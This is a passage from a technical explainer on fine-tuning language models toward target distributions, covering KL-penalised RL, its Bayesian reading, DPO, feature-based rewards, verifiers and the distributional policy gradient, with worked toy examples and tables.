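For s = 0.001, roughly the frequency of "amazing" in GPT-2's texts, the results are as follows.

| β | Multiplier exp(1/β) | Success rate under p | KL(p‖a) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
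| 0.145 | 989 | 50% | 2.74 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.43 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.9998% | 6.91 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the target from mostly failed outputs to mostly successful ones, but halving it again changes little. How low β must be to do this depends on the base model. If the base model already succeeds half the time, β = 0.2 gives a success rate of 99.3% instead of 13%. A developer who trains on many prompts with a single β therefore sets very different target success rates for easy and hard prompts.

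The scale of the reward matters too, because the target depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the target, since it multiplies Z and every score by the same factor.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues also argue that reward maximisation cannot express a requirement such as "half of all biographies should be about women", because a reward scores one text at a time. This is true without a penalty, but with a penalty and β ≈ 0.396, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman gives exactly the gender-balanced target from the previous section. The reward does not specify the proportion of one half, so the designer has to work out β from the proportion of the base model's biographies that are about women (7.4%), which is the same task as finding λ.

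### Maximising reward without a penalty

If β is zero, the objective is just the average reward. An average cannot exceed the highest reward of any single text, so a policy that always produces the best text is optimal. If several texts tie for best, every mixture of them is optimal, including a policy that repeats just one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this concentration on the highest-reward texts distribution collapse. They cite reports of less fluent or less varied output after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks.

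The optimum would be degenerate even if training tried every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the problem is separate from poor exploration and faulty rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give two reasons to keep the whole distribution even when a user wants only the best output, such as the best translation. Developers can use the distribution to measure how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor.

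A very small β and β = 0 imply different targets. As β shrinks towards zero, p approaches the base model restricted to the texts with the highest reward, with their relative probabilities unchanged. At β = 0, a policy that always outputs one of those texts scores as well as this distribution. In the toy world, the filtered base model and the policy that always outputs "she sings" both have an average reward of 1, and only the penalty favours the filtered base model.

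### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs. The rule takes a prior distribution, multiplies each possibility's probability by how well it fits the evidence, and renormalises to obtain the posterior. Here a(x) is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is how well x fits the evidence, and p(x) is the posterior.

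To make this precise for β = 1, they introduce a yes-or-no event whose probability given text x is exp(r(x)). If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive, the event is "this text is inoffensive", and p is the distribution of base-model texts given that event. For exp(r(x)) to be a probability, r(x) must never be positive. Any reward with an upper limit can be made to satisfy this by subtracting a constant, which leaves the target unchanged.

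Training then becomes variational inference, in which one approximates an intractable posterior with a distribution that is easier to use. Dividing the equation in step 4 by β gives

J(π)/β = ln Z − KL(π‖p).

The left side is at most ln Z, and statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. The penalty thus follows from the inference problem, rather than being added as a safeguard as it would be in a reinforcement learning account.

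The Bayesian analogy gives less help with choosing β. In one experiment, Go, Korbak and colleagues set r(x) = ln φ(x), where φ(x) is a classifier's probability that a text is positive, and used β = 0.1. The second factor in the target is then φ(x) to the tenth power. For example, the base model might assign equal probability to two texts, one with φ = 0.99 and the other with φ = 0.5. The target would favour the first by about 2 to 1 with β = 1, but by 926 to 1 with β = 0.1, as if ten independent classifiers had all given the same probabilities. Bayes's rule alone would not justify counting one classifier ten times, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view offers limited guidance on such settings.

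They also note that their account does not yet explain a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that the average reward rose during training roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The exact targets follow such a curve if the base model's rewards are normally distributed, with the average reward increasing by √(2·KL(p‖a)) times the standard deviation of those rewards. This only suggests an explanation, because a half-trained policy need not match the target for any β.

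"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues more broadly that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. It claims that maximising reward without a divergence from a target leads to collapse, whereas minimising such a divergence works well even outside reinforcement learning. For the second point, it cites generation with distributional control (GDC), the method of Khalifa and colleagues. KL-penalised RL cannot show which framework is right, because its objective J(π) and −KL(π‖p) always rank policies identically.

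The Bayesian view suggests other algorithms, because a posterior can be sampled as well as approximated by training. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use sampling to approximate the target distribution of an AI agent whose underlying language model they can query but not modify.

### Rewards from human comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each one a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect comparisons and infer a reward from them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. A model, normally one already fine-tuned on good examples, produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and labellers choose the better answer in each pair. The developers then assume that

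probability that people prefer x to y = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that a person prefers output x to output y depends only on the difference between their scores, r(x) − r(y). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. Developers train a neural network to output r(x) by adjusting it to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

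The comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant, because adding the same number to the rewards of all its answers changes no preference probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding this constant doesn't change the target distribution either, because it cancels in the same way.

Suppose 75% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the target multiplies the base model's ratio of A to B by 3 to the power 1/β. If the base model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the target makes A three times as likely as B, matching the labellers' split. With β = 0.1, it makes A 59,049 times as likely. The answer preferred by a quarter of the labellers then almost never appears, even though the reward model fits their preferences correctly.

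Disagreement of this size is normal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two projects in which labellers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a split implies a small difference in quality, whether everyone finds the two answers nearly equal or two groups hold firm and opposite views.

Giving each answer a single number also rules out cyclic preferences. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the reward differences add up to ln 9, which implies that 90% prefer A to C. If most people instead prefer C to A, no reward function fits, so no target of the form a(x)·exp(r(x)/β) represents their preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids this restriction by scoring pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each pair's score is the difference between two rewards.

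### Solving for the reward

RLHF first fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, combines these stages by reading the formula for the target backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β ln(p(x)/a(x)) + β ln Z.

This expression is useless for scoring a single answer, because nobody can compute Z. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt and so share the same Z. Subtracting one from the other, we get

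r(x) − r(y) = β ln(p(x)/a(x)) − β ln(p(y)/a(y)).

Z has cancelled. DPO replaces p with the policy π and trains π directly, so that these differences predict the labellers' choices. The loss for a pair in which people preferred x to y is

−ln σ( β ln(π(x)/a(x)) − β ln(π(y)/a(y)) ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The size of the step depends on how wrong the policy's implied rewards are. At the start, when π = a, all implied rewards are zero and every pair has the same weight of one half. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect.

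In the 75% example with β = 0.1, the DPO loss over many labellers is lowest when π's ratio of A to B is 59,049 times the base model's. The RLHF target has the same ratio, so DPO is a different way to train toward the same target.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the starting model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. No policy can achieve higher reward than the exact target at the same divergence, so PPO's lower reward shows that it fell short of the best possible policies. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The largest models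 in these tests had 6 billion parameters.

The two targets match only with enough comparisons and a policy flexible enough to fit them. The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Training can therefore lower both probabilities, as long as the worse answer's falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability can go to texts that no labeller has seen.

### Rewards built from named features

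A reward network outputs one number and gives no reasons for it. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, build the reward from features with names instead. They prompt a language model to score each answer on 13 properties, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and add the answer's length as a fourteenth. After rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, they fit one coefficient per feature to human comparisons, using logistic regression. The reward is the weighted sum

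r(x) = λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λ₁₄φ₁₄(x).

With GPT-3.5 as the scorer and a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the three largest coefficients were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality. If we use this reward in the target, raising an answer's helpfulness by one standard deviation multiplies its score by 1.28 at β = 1 and by 11.7 at β = 0.1.

The resulting target has the same exponential form as one built from several distributional constraints, with coefficients λᵢ/β. It is therefore the closest to the base model of all distributions with the same average scores for helpfulness, factuality and the other attributes. In GDC, the designer chooses the averages and computes the coefficients from them, whereas here human comparisons determine the coefficients up to the factor 1/β, which then determine the averages.

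Go, Kruszewski and colleagues drew 16 answers from a small model, kept the one with the highest reward, and asked Claude 2 to compare it with a random answer from the same batch. They did not train a policy towards the target. On the assistant dataset, the selected answer won 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and 74% with Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Answers selected by a conventional reward model built on Flan-T5-XL won 59% of the time. On a dataset of questions from online forums, the two methods based on Flan-T5-XL won 58% and 56% of the time, within each other's margin of error.

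The feature-based rewards were also more stable. Two of them fitted to separate halves of the data continued to agree when the researchers selected the best of 256 answers, while two conventional reward models increasingly disagreed. A reward with only 14 numbers to fit has less capacity to fit noise in the data. But a quality missing from the list can affect the reward only through features that correlate with it. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reduces this dependence on the designer by finding features automatically. These features did as well as the same number of hand-picked ones, and better when there were more of them.

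### Answer checkers

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can check the answer, giving v(x) = 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose treating the verifier as a pointwise constraint, which gives a filtered target like those in the previous section. Developers more often use it as a 0/1 reward with a KL penalty, for which the target is proportional to a(x)·exp(v(x)/β). The same paper proves that this target approaches the filtered one as β shrinks to zero.

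At any fixed β, the KL-penalised and filtered targets can still differ greatly on hard problems. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the KL-penalised target with β = 0.1 solves it 2.2% of the time, while the filtered target always solves it. The filtered target's divergence from the base model is 13.8 nats, so its penalty at β = 0.1 is 1.38, which exceeds the reward of 1. Some developers drop the penalty, which makes any policy that is always correct optimal, however repetitive its outputs.

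### Equal rewards preserve the base model's ratios

For any two texts x and y, the target for a reward satisfies

p(x)/p(y) = a(x)/a(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 for any β, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, which the base model produces 0.9% and 0.1% of the time. The filtered target produces them 90% and 10% of the time. The KL-penalised target with β = 0.1 produces them 89.6% and just under 10% of the time, with the remaining 0.4% going to wrong answers. The ratio is 9 to 1 in all three distributions. In Bayesian terms, evidence that supports two hypotheses equally leaves their prior odds unchanged. DPO also keeps the base model's ratio when labellers split evenly between the two answers.

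A trained policy with a ratio of 9 to 1 has therefore reached its target, and further training towards that target will not make the rarer answer more common. A policy with a ratio of 99 to 1 has missed the target. The target's diversity depends on the base model's diversity. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a strong KL penalty preserved a high diversity score on a task where the initial model already had one.

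Small errors in the reward can change the ratio a lot. With β = 0.1, if the reward model scores the common answer 0.22 higher than the rare one, the ratio rises from 9:1 to about 81:1. If it scores the rare answer 0.22 higher instead, the ratio falls to about 1:1.

A designer who wants the two answers to appear equally often can also use a distributional constraint. This multiplies the rare answer's probability relative to the common one by 9, and adds 0.51 nats to the 4.61 nats of KL divergence from the original model that filtering already introduces. But the designer has to know both answers in advance, or have a feature that tells them apart. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more automatic remedy, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Outcomes then tend to appear in proportion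 to their rewards, so two equally good answers would appear equally often.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what counts as a different answer. Most correct solutions can be rewritten in many clumsy ways that a verifier would also accept. If each rewrite counted as a separate answer and all answers were equally likely, most of the probability would go to clumsy versions. The base model's probability ratios keep those versions rare.

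## How can a model be trained towards a target it cannot sample from?

A score for complete texts determines a target distribution, but an autoregressive model needs a probability for each next token. An exact formula connects the two. It usually requires far too much computation to use, but it shows what a trained policy has to learn.

### The exact next-token probabilities

The score is a product P(x) = a(x)·b(x), where a(x) is the base model's probability of the text x, and b(x) is a filter, an exponential of weighted features, or exp(r(x)/β). For an unfinished text s, V(s) is the average of b(x) over the complete texts x that the base model samples when it continues s. The scores of all texts beginning with s then add up to a(s)·V(s), where a(s) is the probability that the base model begins a text with s.

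To find the target's probability for a next token w, we divide the total score of the texts beginning with sw (s followed by w) by the total for those beginning with s:

p(w | s) = a(sw)·V(sw) / (a(s)·V(s)) = a(w | s) · V(sw)/V(s).

The target's next-token probability is therefore the base model's probability times the expected future score after the token, divided by the expected future score before it.

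In the four-text world with the target built for singing, "she" leads to running and singing equally often, so V(she) = (1 + 3)/2 = 2. "He" leads to singing one time in six, so V(he) = (5·1 + 1·3)/6 ≈ 1.33. Before the first word, V equals Z, which is 1.6. The target therefore starts with "she" with probability 0.4 · 2/1.6 = 0.5, as we found earlier by adding up whole texts. After "she", it continues with "sings" with probability 0.5 · 3/2 = 0.75.

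If b is a filter, V(s) is the probability that the base model will go on to meet the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that GPT-2's text contains "amazing". Once the word has appeared, V is 1, and the target's next-token probabilities equal GPT-2's. Until then, the target raises or lowers GPT-2's probability for each token according to how much that token changes the chance that "amazing" will appear.

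Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that this conversion gives exactly one autoregressive model for each target and also works in reverse. Their procedure starts from finished texts and moves backwards one token at a time. In the toy world, the scores of "she runs" and "she sings" add up to 0.8 for "she", the scores of the two texts that start with "he" add up to 0.8 for "he", and these two totals add up to 1.6 for the empty text. Written in logarithms, this calculation is a case of the soft Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning researchers use when they want an agent to earn reward while keeping its behaviour varied.

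Predicting one token at a time therefore does not in itself prevent a model from planning ahead, because the correct next-token probabilities already account for every possible continuation. But the proof allows a separate number for every prefix and token, while a real network has to produce all these numbers from a limited set of parameters.

### Why the exact formula is intractable

The computation needed for the backward procedure grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length. Estimating V(s) from sampled continuations avoids the full sum but still takes a lot of computation. If one continuation in a thousand contains "amazing", each estimate needs many thousands of continuations, and each candidate token needs its own estimate.

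A better algorithm can help with some scores but not all. Suppose b(x) is 1 if the text x consists of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that make the formula true, and 0 otherwise. A program can quickly compute b(x) for a finished text. But after a formula, the target gives "true" a positive probability as the first value only if some solution begins with "true". Anyone who could compute the exact next-token probabilities could therefore solve any solvable formula by choosing a value with positive probability at each step. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

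*Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a result by Lin and colleagues (2021) that some next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute. Even approximating them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that conditioning a model exactly on a property of the complete text can be hard even when the model's next-token probabilities are quick to compute.

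These are worst cases, and a requirement such as "contains the word amazing" is much less like a puzzle. A network may learn a useful approximation to V without computing the sum. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes autoregressive models in general as networks that model the sum over possible futures directly.

### If samples were available

If developers had samples from the target, they could simply fine-tune the model on them, as they would on any collection of text. Parshakova and colleagues call this distillation. In their first experiments with random bit strings, they obtained the samples by rejection sampling, which draws texts from a proposal q and keeps each with a probability proportional to P(x)/q(x). This method requires a known upper limit on the ratio.

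When the target requires every text to contain the word "amazing", rejection sampling means keeping only the samples that contain it. Khalifa and colleagues took about 48 hours to sample a million texts from GPT-2, of which 4,600 contained the word. They set aside 500 of these for validation and fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on the rest. The model with the lowest validation loss used "amazing" in only 56% of its texts. Further training raised this share but also raised the validation loss, which indicates that the model was memorising its training texts.

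Training on exact samples therefore did not make the model match the target exactly. The researchers take this as a hint that a model may be unable to meet some requirements fully without moving far from its starting point. The test is weak evidence for that, because 4,100 examples is a small training set and a larger one might have delayed the memorisation. Even this many examples would be hard to collect for rarer words. "Wikileaks" appears in about 8 of every 100,000 GPT-2 texts, so a million texts would yield only about 80 examples.

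### The distributional policy gradient

The distributional policy gradient (DPG) replaces samples from the target with weighted samples from a proposal. Its training objective is the forward KL, KL(p‖π). We can derive the gradient in five steps, writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters:

1. By definition, KL(p‖π) = Σₓ p(x) ln p(x) − Σₓ p(x) ln π(x).
2. Only the second sum depends on the policy, so ∇KL(p‖π) = −Σₓ p(x) ∇ln π(x).
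3. Substituting P(x)/Z for p(x), we get −(1/Z) Σₓ P(x) ∇ln π(x).
4. Multiplying and dividing by q(x), we get −(1/Z) Σₓ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) · ∇ln π(x).
5. This sum is an average over texts drawn from q, so ∇KL(p‖π) = −(1/Z) · (average of P(x)/q(x) · ∇ln π(x) under q).

The vector ∇ln π(x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the probability of x fastest. To reduce the KL divergence, the algorithm draws a text x from q and changes the parameters by

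(learning rate) · P(x)/q(x) · ∇ln π(x).

The factor 1/Z is the same for every text, so the learning rate can absorb it. This is importance sampling again, so q must assign nonzero probability to every text that has a positive score. Other measures of mismatch lead to other weights.

For an autoregressive policy, ln π(x) is a sum over tokens, so a text's weight applies equally to each of its tokens. A weight that depends on how a text ends therefore also affects how the policy learns to begin. In the first section's ten draws from the toy base model, seven texts were about running and three about singing, and the four that opened with "she" held half the total weight. Training on these weighted texts pushes the policy towards opening with "she" half the time, which is the correct probability.

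When q is the base model, the average weight of the sampled texts that begin with s estimates V(s). DPG therefore approximates the exact formula without estimating V separately for each prefix. The network also generalises across similar prefixes, which is necessary because most long prefixes appear only once in training.

### Choosing and replacing the proposal

Parshakova and colleagues sampled from a fixed proposal and replaced it with the current policy only when the policy had a lower perplexity on validation data. This worked much better than their first approach, which was to sample from the policy itself, so that each weight was P(x)/π(x). Training had difficulty converging with that approach, probably in part because every update changed the distribution they were sampling from.

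Experiments compared DPG with distillation on 30-bit strings containing a fixed pattern, a case in which it was also possible to sample from the target. Averaged over several patterns and random seeds, DPG's cross-entropy on test strings, a measure of how poorly a model predicts them, was 0.4% to 1.9% higher than distillation's, but its policies produced the pattern 2% to 25% more often. With only 500 training strings, the DPG policy produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the initial network. With 20,000, the initial network was already nearly perfect and DPG made almost no difference.

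Khalifa and colleagues had no validation data from the target, so they compared estimated KL divergences instead. Their version, KL-adaptive DPG, works as follows:

1. Start with two copies of the base model, one as the policy π and one as the proposal q.
2. Draw a batch of texts from q and compute the weight P(x)/q(x) of each.
3. Update π with the weighted gradients.
4. Use the same texts to estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q).
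5. If π is closer to the target than q is, replace q with a copy of π. Return to step 2.

A proposal closer to the target wastes fewer samples. Suppose "amazing" appears in 0.1% of the original GPT-2's texts. With GPT-2 as the proposal, a batch of 1,000 texts contains one with the word on average. With a policy that uses the word in 10% of its texts as the proposal, the batch contains about 100. If q matched p exactly, every sampled text would have the same weight, Z, and the algorithm would become ordinary supervised training on fresh samples from the target.

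Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive proposals with a fixed one in experiments that each required the text to contain "US", "Paris" or "Vampire". These words appear in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 GPT-2 texts, respectively. Each experiment ran for 10,000 updates with three random seeds. The adaptive versions converged much faster, and their advantage was larger for rarer words. Comparing the distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts, worked about as well as comparing them by KL divergence.

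### Estimating Z and the remaining mismatch

Step 4 of the algorithm seems to require the target probabilities, which nobody can compute. But substituting P(x)/Z for p(x) in the definition of the forward KL gives

KL(p‖π) = −ln Z + Σₓ p(x) ln( P(x)/π(x) ).

We can rewrite the remaining sum as an average over the proposal, as in the derivation of the gradient:

KL(p‖π) = −ln Z + (1/Z) · (average of P(x)/q(x) · ln( P(x)/π(x) ) under q).

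The average of the weights P(x)/q(x) estimates Z, so one batch of texts sampled from q is enough to estimate the gradient, Z and the divergence from the target, without any samples from p.

We can check it with the same ten toy texts. Their total weight is 16, so the estimate of Z is 1.6. Before training, π and q both equal the base model, and P(x)/π(x) is 1 for running and 3 for singing. The estimated divergence is −ln 1.6 + (1/16) · (3·3·ln 3) ≈ 0.148, which equals the exact value of KL(p‖a).

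Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of Z, and Z stays the same while the policy changes. Khalifa and colleagues therefore keep a running average over all batches. The estimate improves as samples accumulate and as later proposals get closer to the target.

The estimates are least reliable at the start of training, when the proposal may miss groups of texts that are common under the target. If no sampled text contains a required word, the estimate of Z is zero and the formula for the divergence is undefined. If the samples cover only one kind of acceptable text, the estimated divergence can be small even though the policy never produces the other kinds.

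### A reward that depends on the policy

The DPG update resembles REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE samples a text x from the policy π and changes the parameters in proportion to R(x)·∇ln π(x), where R(x) is the reward. When DPG samples from the policy, it replaces R(x) with P(x)/π(x). We call this ratio a pseudo-reward because it depends on the policy and the goal is not to maximise its average.

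The table gives P(x)/π(x) in the toy world for three policies. The last policy gives "she sings" a probability of 0.7, well above its target of 0.375, and gives each of the other texts 0.1.

| Text x | P(x) | π = base model | π = target | π favours "she sings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he runs | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| he sings | 0.3 | 3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| she runs | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| she sings | 0.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
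| Average under π | | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A text's pseudo-reward falls as the policy makes it more probable. "She sings" has one of the highest pseudo-rewards under the base model but the lowest under the policy that overproduces it, so the algorithm starts to favour the texts that policy produces too rarely. When the policy matches the target, all four texts have the same pseudo-reward, and the algorithm stops pushing the policy towards any of them. An ordinary reward stays the same however often the policy produces a text, which is why maximising it can lead to a policy that repeats one output.

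The average pseudo-reward in the last row is Z for every policy that gives all four texts some probability, because Σₓ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σₓ P(x). Trying to maximise it would therefore achieve nothing.

Korbak and colleagues explain how DPG can still make progress. When a reward R depends on the policy, the gradient of its average has two parts:

∇(average of R) = (average of R·∇ln π) + (average of ∇R).

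The first part comes from changing which texts the policy produces, and the second from changing the rewards of those texts. An ordinary reward doesn't depend on the policy, so the second part is zero. When the reward is P(x)/π(x), the two parts cancel because their sum is the gradient of the constant Z. DPG uses only the first part, which points towards a lower KL(p‖π), as derived above.

KL-penalised RL also has a reward that depends on the policy, r(x) − β ln(π(x)/a(x)). There the second part is −β times the average of ∇ln π(x) under π. This average is always zero, because

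Σₓ π(x) ∇ln π(x) = Σₓ ∇π(x) = ∇(Σₓ π(x)) = ∇1 = 0.

Dropping the second part therefore changes nothing, and KL-penalised RL does maximise its average reward.

### Rare successes and noisy gradients

The gradient estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. Suppose the target allows only texts that contain a certain word, which appears in one base-model text in a thousand. Early in training, with the base model as the proposal, texts with the word have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, so they contribute nothing to the update. About 77% of batches of 256 texts don't include the word, and neither do about 13% of batches of 2,048.

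The estimate of Z is just as noisy. Its typical error is about twice the true value with 256 texts and about 70% of the true value with 2,048. The number of texts needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly as 1/Z. For a filtered target, 1/Z = exp(KL(p‖a)), so each additional nat of divergence from the base model multiplies the number of texts needed by about 2.7.

These figures depend on how common the word is. Korbak and colleagues report "amazing" in 1 in 10,000 GPT-2 texts, a tenth of the frequency that Khalifa and colleagues give. At that frequency, 97% of the early batches of 256 would not contain the word.

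Noise remains a problem even after the policy reaches the target. In the table, every pseudo-reward is then 1.6, so each sampled text still pushes up its own probability. These pushes cancel when we average over all texts, but not in a finite batch. A batch that happens to contain too many texts about running moves the policy towards running, and later batches have to correct the error.

### Subtracting Z

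Reinforcement learning researchers reduce this noise by subtracting a number, called a baseline, from the reward. Since the average of ∇ln π(x) under π is zero, subtracting the same number B from every reward doesn't change the average gradient:

average of (R(x) − B)·∇ln π(x) = average of R(x)·∇ln π(x).

A common choice for B is the policy's average reward, which makes texts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Korbak and colleagues apply the same rule to DPG. The average of P(x)/π(x) is Z, so the baseline is Z and the weight becomes P(x)/π(x) − Z.

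Texts drawn from a separate proposal q need a correction. The baseline is then Z·π(x)/q(x), and the weight is

P(x)/q(x) − Z·π(x)/q(x) = Z · (p(x) − π(x))/q(x).

The right-hand side is positive for texts that the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. When π equals p, it is zero for every text, so a finite batch no longer changes a policy that has reached its target. Korbak and colleagues also note that the average absolute value of (p(x) − π(x))/q(x) under the proposal is twice the total variation distance between target and policy, so the same samples give a second measure of progress.

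In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward changes with the policy, so developers have to keep re-estimating it. Z doesn't change, so samples from the whole training run can contribute to its estimate. Z isn't the best possible constant, because the one that minimizes variance also depends on the size of the gradient for each text, but practitioners seldom use that one even in ordinary reinforcement learning.

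The baseline helps little at the start of training. Suppose the policy serves as its own proposal, produces a required word in a share s of its texts, and keeps those texts in the right proportions to one another. The weight is then Z/s for a success and 0 for a failure. Subtracting the baseline Z reduces the average squared weight by the fraction s, which is 0.1% when one text in a thousand succeeds, 50% when half do, and 100% when all do. Addressing the scarcity of early successes requires a better proposal or larger batches.

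In 2022, Korbak and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, using KL-adaptive DPG with and without the baseline. On the "amazing" task, they varied the batch size from 256 to 2,048 texts.

| Batch size | Baseline | Samples until half the texts contained "amazing" |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Yes | 1 million |
| 256 | No | Never reached |
| 2,048 | Yes | 4 million |

With the baseline, the small batches needed about 3,900 updates and the large ones about 1,950. Larger batches made each update more useful, but not by enough to justify eight times as many texts. On a task that required four topics in equal shares, the baseline also improved the results at every batch size, most clearly with small batches. The baseline lowered the variance of the gradient in separate measurements on two tasks with three random seeds each.

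The comparison supports the baseline, although it covers one small model and the researchers gave no error bars, saying that differences between random seeds were negligible. It doesn't show that DPG is more efficient than filtering for a word this common. Khalifa and colleagues also used a million samples when they filtered GPT-2's texts and fine-tuned on those that contained the word, and the resulting model reached 56%. DPG should have a greater advantage for rarer words, because its proposal improves during training while the yield from filtering the base model stays the same.

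Korbak and colleagues suggest further reducing variance by learning a value function, which predicts the expected outcome from an unfinished text, much as V(s) does in the exact formula. Algorithms such as soft Q-learning already combine learned values with a target for each individual action, so the target changes whenever the learned values do. In DPG, the target is a distribution over whole texts and stays fixed throughout training.

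### Targets that depend on a prompt

Tasks such as translation and summarisation have a separate target for each input. Given a prompt c, the score of an output x is P(x | c) = a(x | c)·b(x, c), and

Z_c = Σₓ P(x | c),  p(x | c) = P(x | c)/Z_c.

Parshakova and colleagues already defined targets and partition functions in this form in 2019, but they ran their experiments without prompts. The same four researchers who added the baseline to DPG developed the conditional version, CDPG, in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022). Its objective is the forward KL averaged over prompts. Repeating the earlier derivation for each prompt gives the gradient

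−average over c of [ (1/Z_c) · (average of P(x | c)/π(x | c) · ∇ln π(x | c) under π) ].

Here Z_c differs between prompts, so the learning rate can no longer absorb it. Each training step therefore has to estimate it:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt c, draw several outputs from the policy and compute their weights P(x | c)/π(x | c).
3. Average these weights to estimate Z_c.
4. Divide each weight by the estimate for its prompt, and update the policy.

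Suppose the base model meets a requirement half the time for one prompt and once in 200 attempts for another. The average weights at the start of training are then 0.5 and 0.005, so without the division, the easy prompt would have 100 times as much influence on the updates as the hard one. A policy flexible enough to match every target exactly would still have the same optimum, because each prompt's divergence is lowest at its own target. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts and its training ends early, so it would learn mainly from the easy ones.

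Dividing by the estimate of Z_c can only partly correct the imbalance, because the estimate uses few samples. With eight outputs per prompt, the easy prompt yields at least one success 99.6% of the time, but the hard prompt does so only 3.9% of the time. Otherwise, the hard prompt's estimate is zero and it contributes nothing, so it produces an update about 25 times less often than the easy prompt. Estimates from other prompts cannot be used instead, because each prompt has its own Z_c, and a running average helps only if the same prompt recurs often enough.

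## Which measure of mismatch should training minimise?

The distributional policy gradient (DPG) lowers the forward KL, KL(p‖π), while KL-penalised RL lowers the reverse KL, KL(π‖p). Each is zero only when the policy π equals the target p, so both have the same best solution if the policy can represent the target exactly. Otherwise their best solutions differ, and the choice of measure determines which mistakes the trained model makes.

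### When the policy cannot match the target

Suppose the target produces "AA" half the time and "BB" half the time, but the policy must choose each letter independently. The policy can set only the probability u of "A" in the first position and the probability v of "A" in the second, and no choice of u and v matches the target.

The forward KL splits into a separate term for each position:

KL(p‖π) = −ln 2 − ½ ln( u(1 − u) ) − ½ ln( v(1 − v) ).

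Each term is lowest at one half. The best policy then gives all four strings a probability of 25%, so half of its outputs are invalid.

The reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to "AB" or "BA". Only two policies avoid this, one that always produces "AA" and one that always produces "BB". Both produce only valid outputs, but each misses half of the target distribution.

| Policy | AA | BB | Invalid | KL(p‖π) | KL(π‖p) | Total variation |
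|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" 50% of the time in each position | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 | infinite | 0.50 |
| "A" 71% of the time in each position | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0.88 | infinite | 0.41 |
| Always "AA" | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 | 0.50 |

In the table, total variation distance is lowest for the lopsided policy in the middle row. Researchers call forward KL mass-covering because it favours policies that cover everything the target produces. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because it favours policies that concentrate on one region of high probability, or mode.

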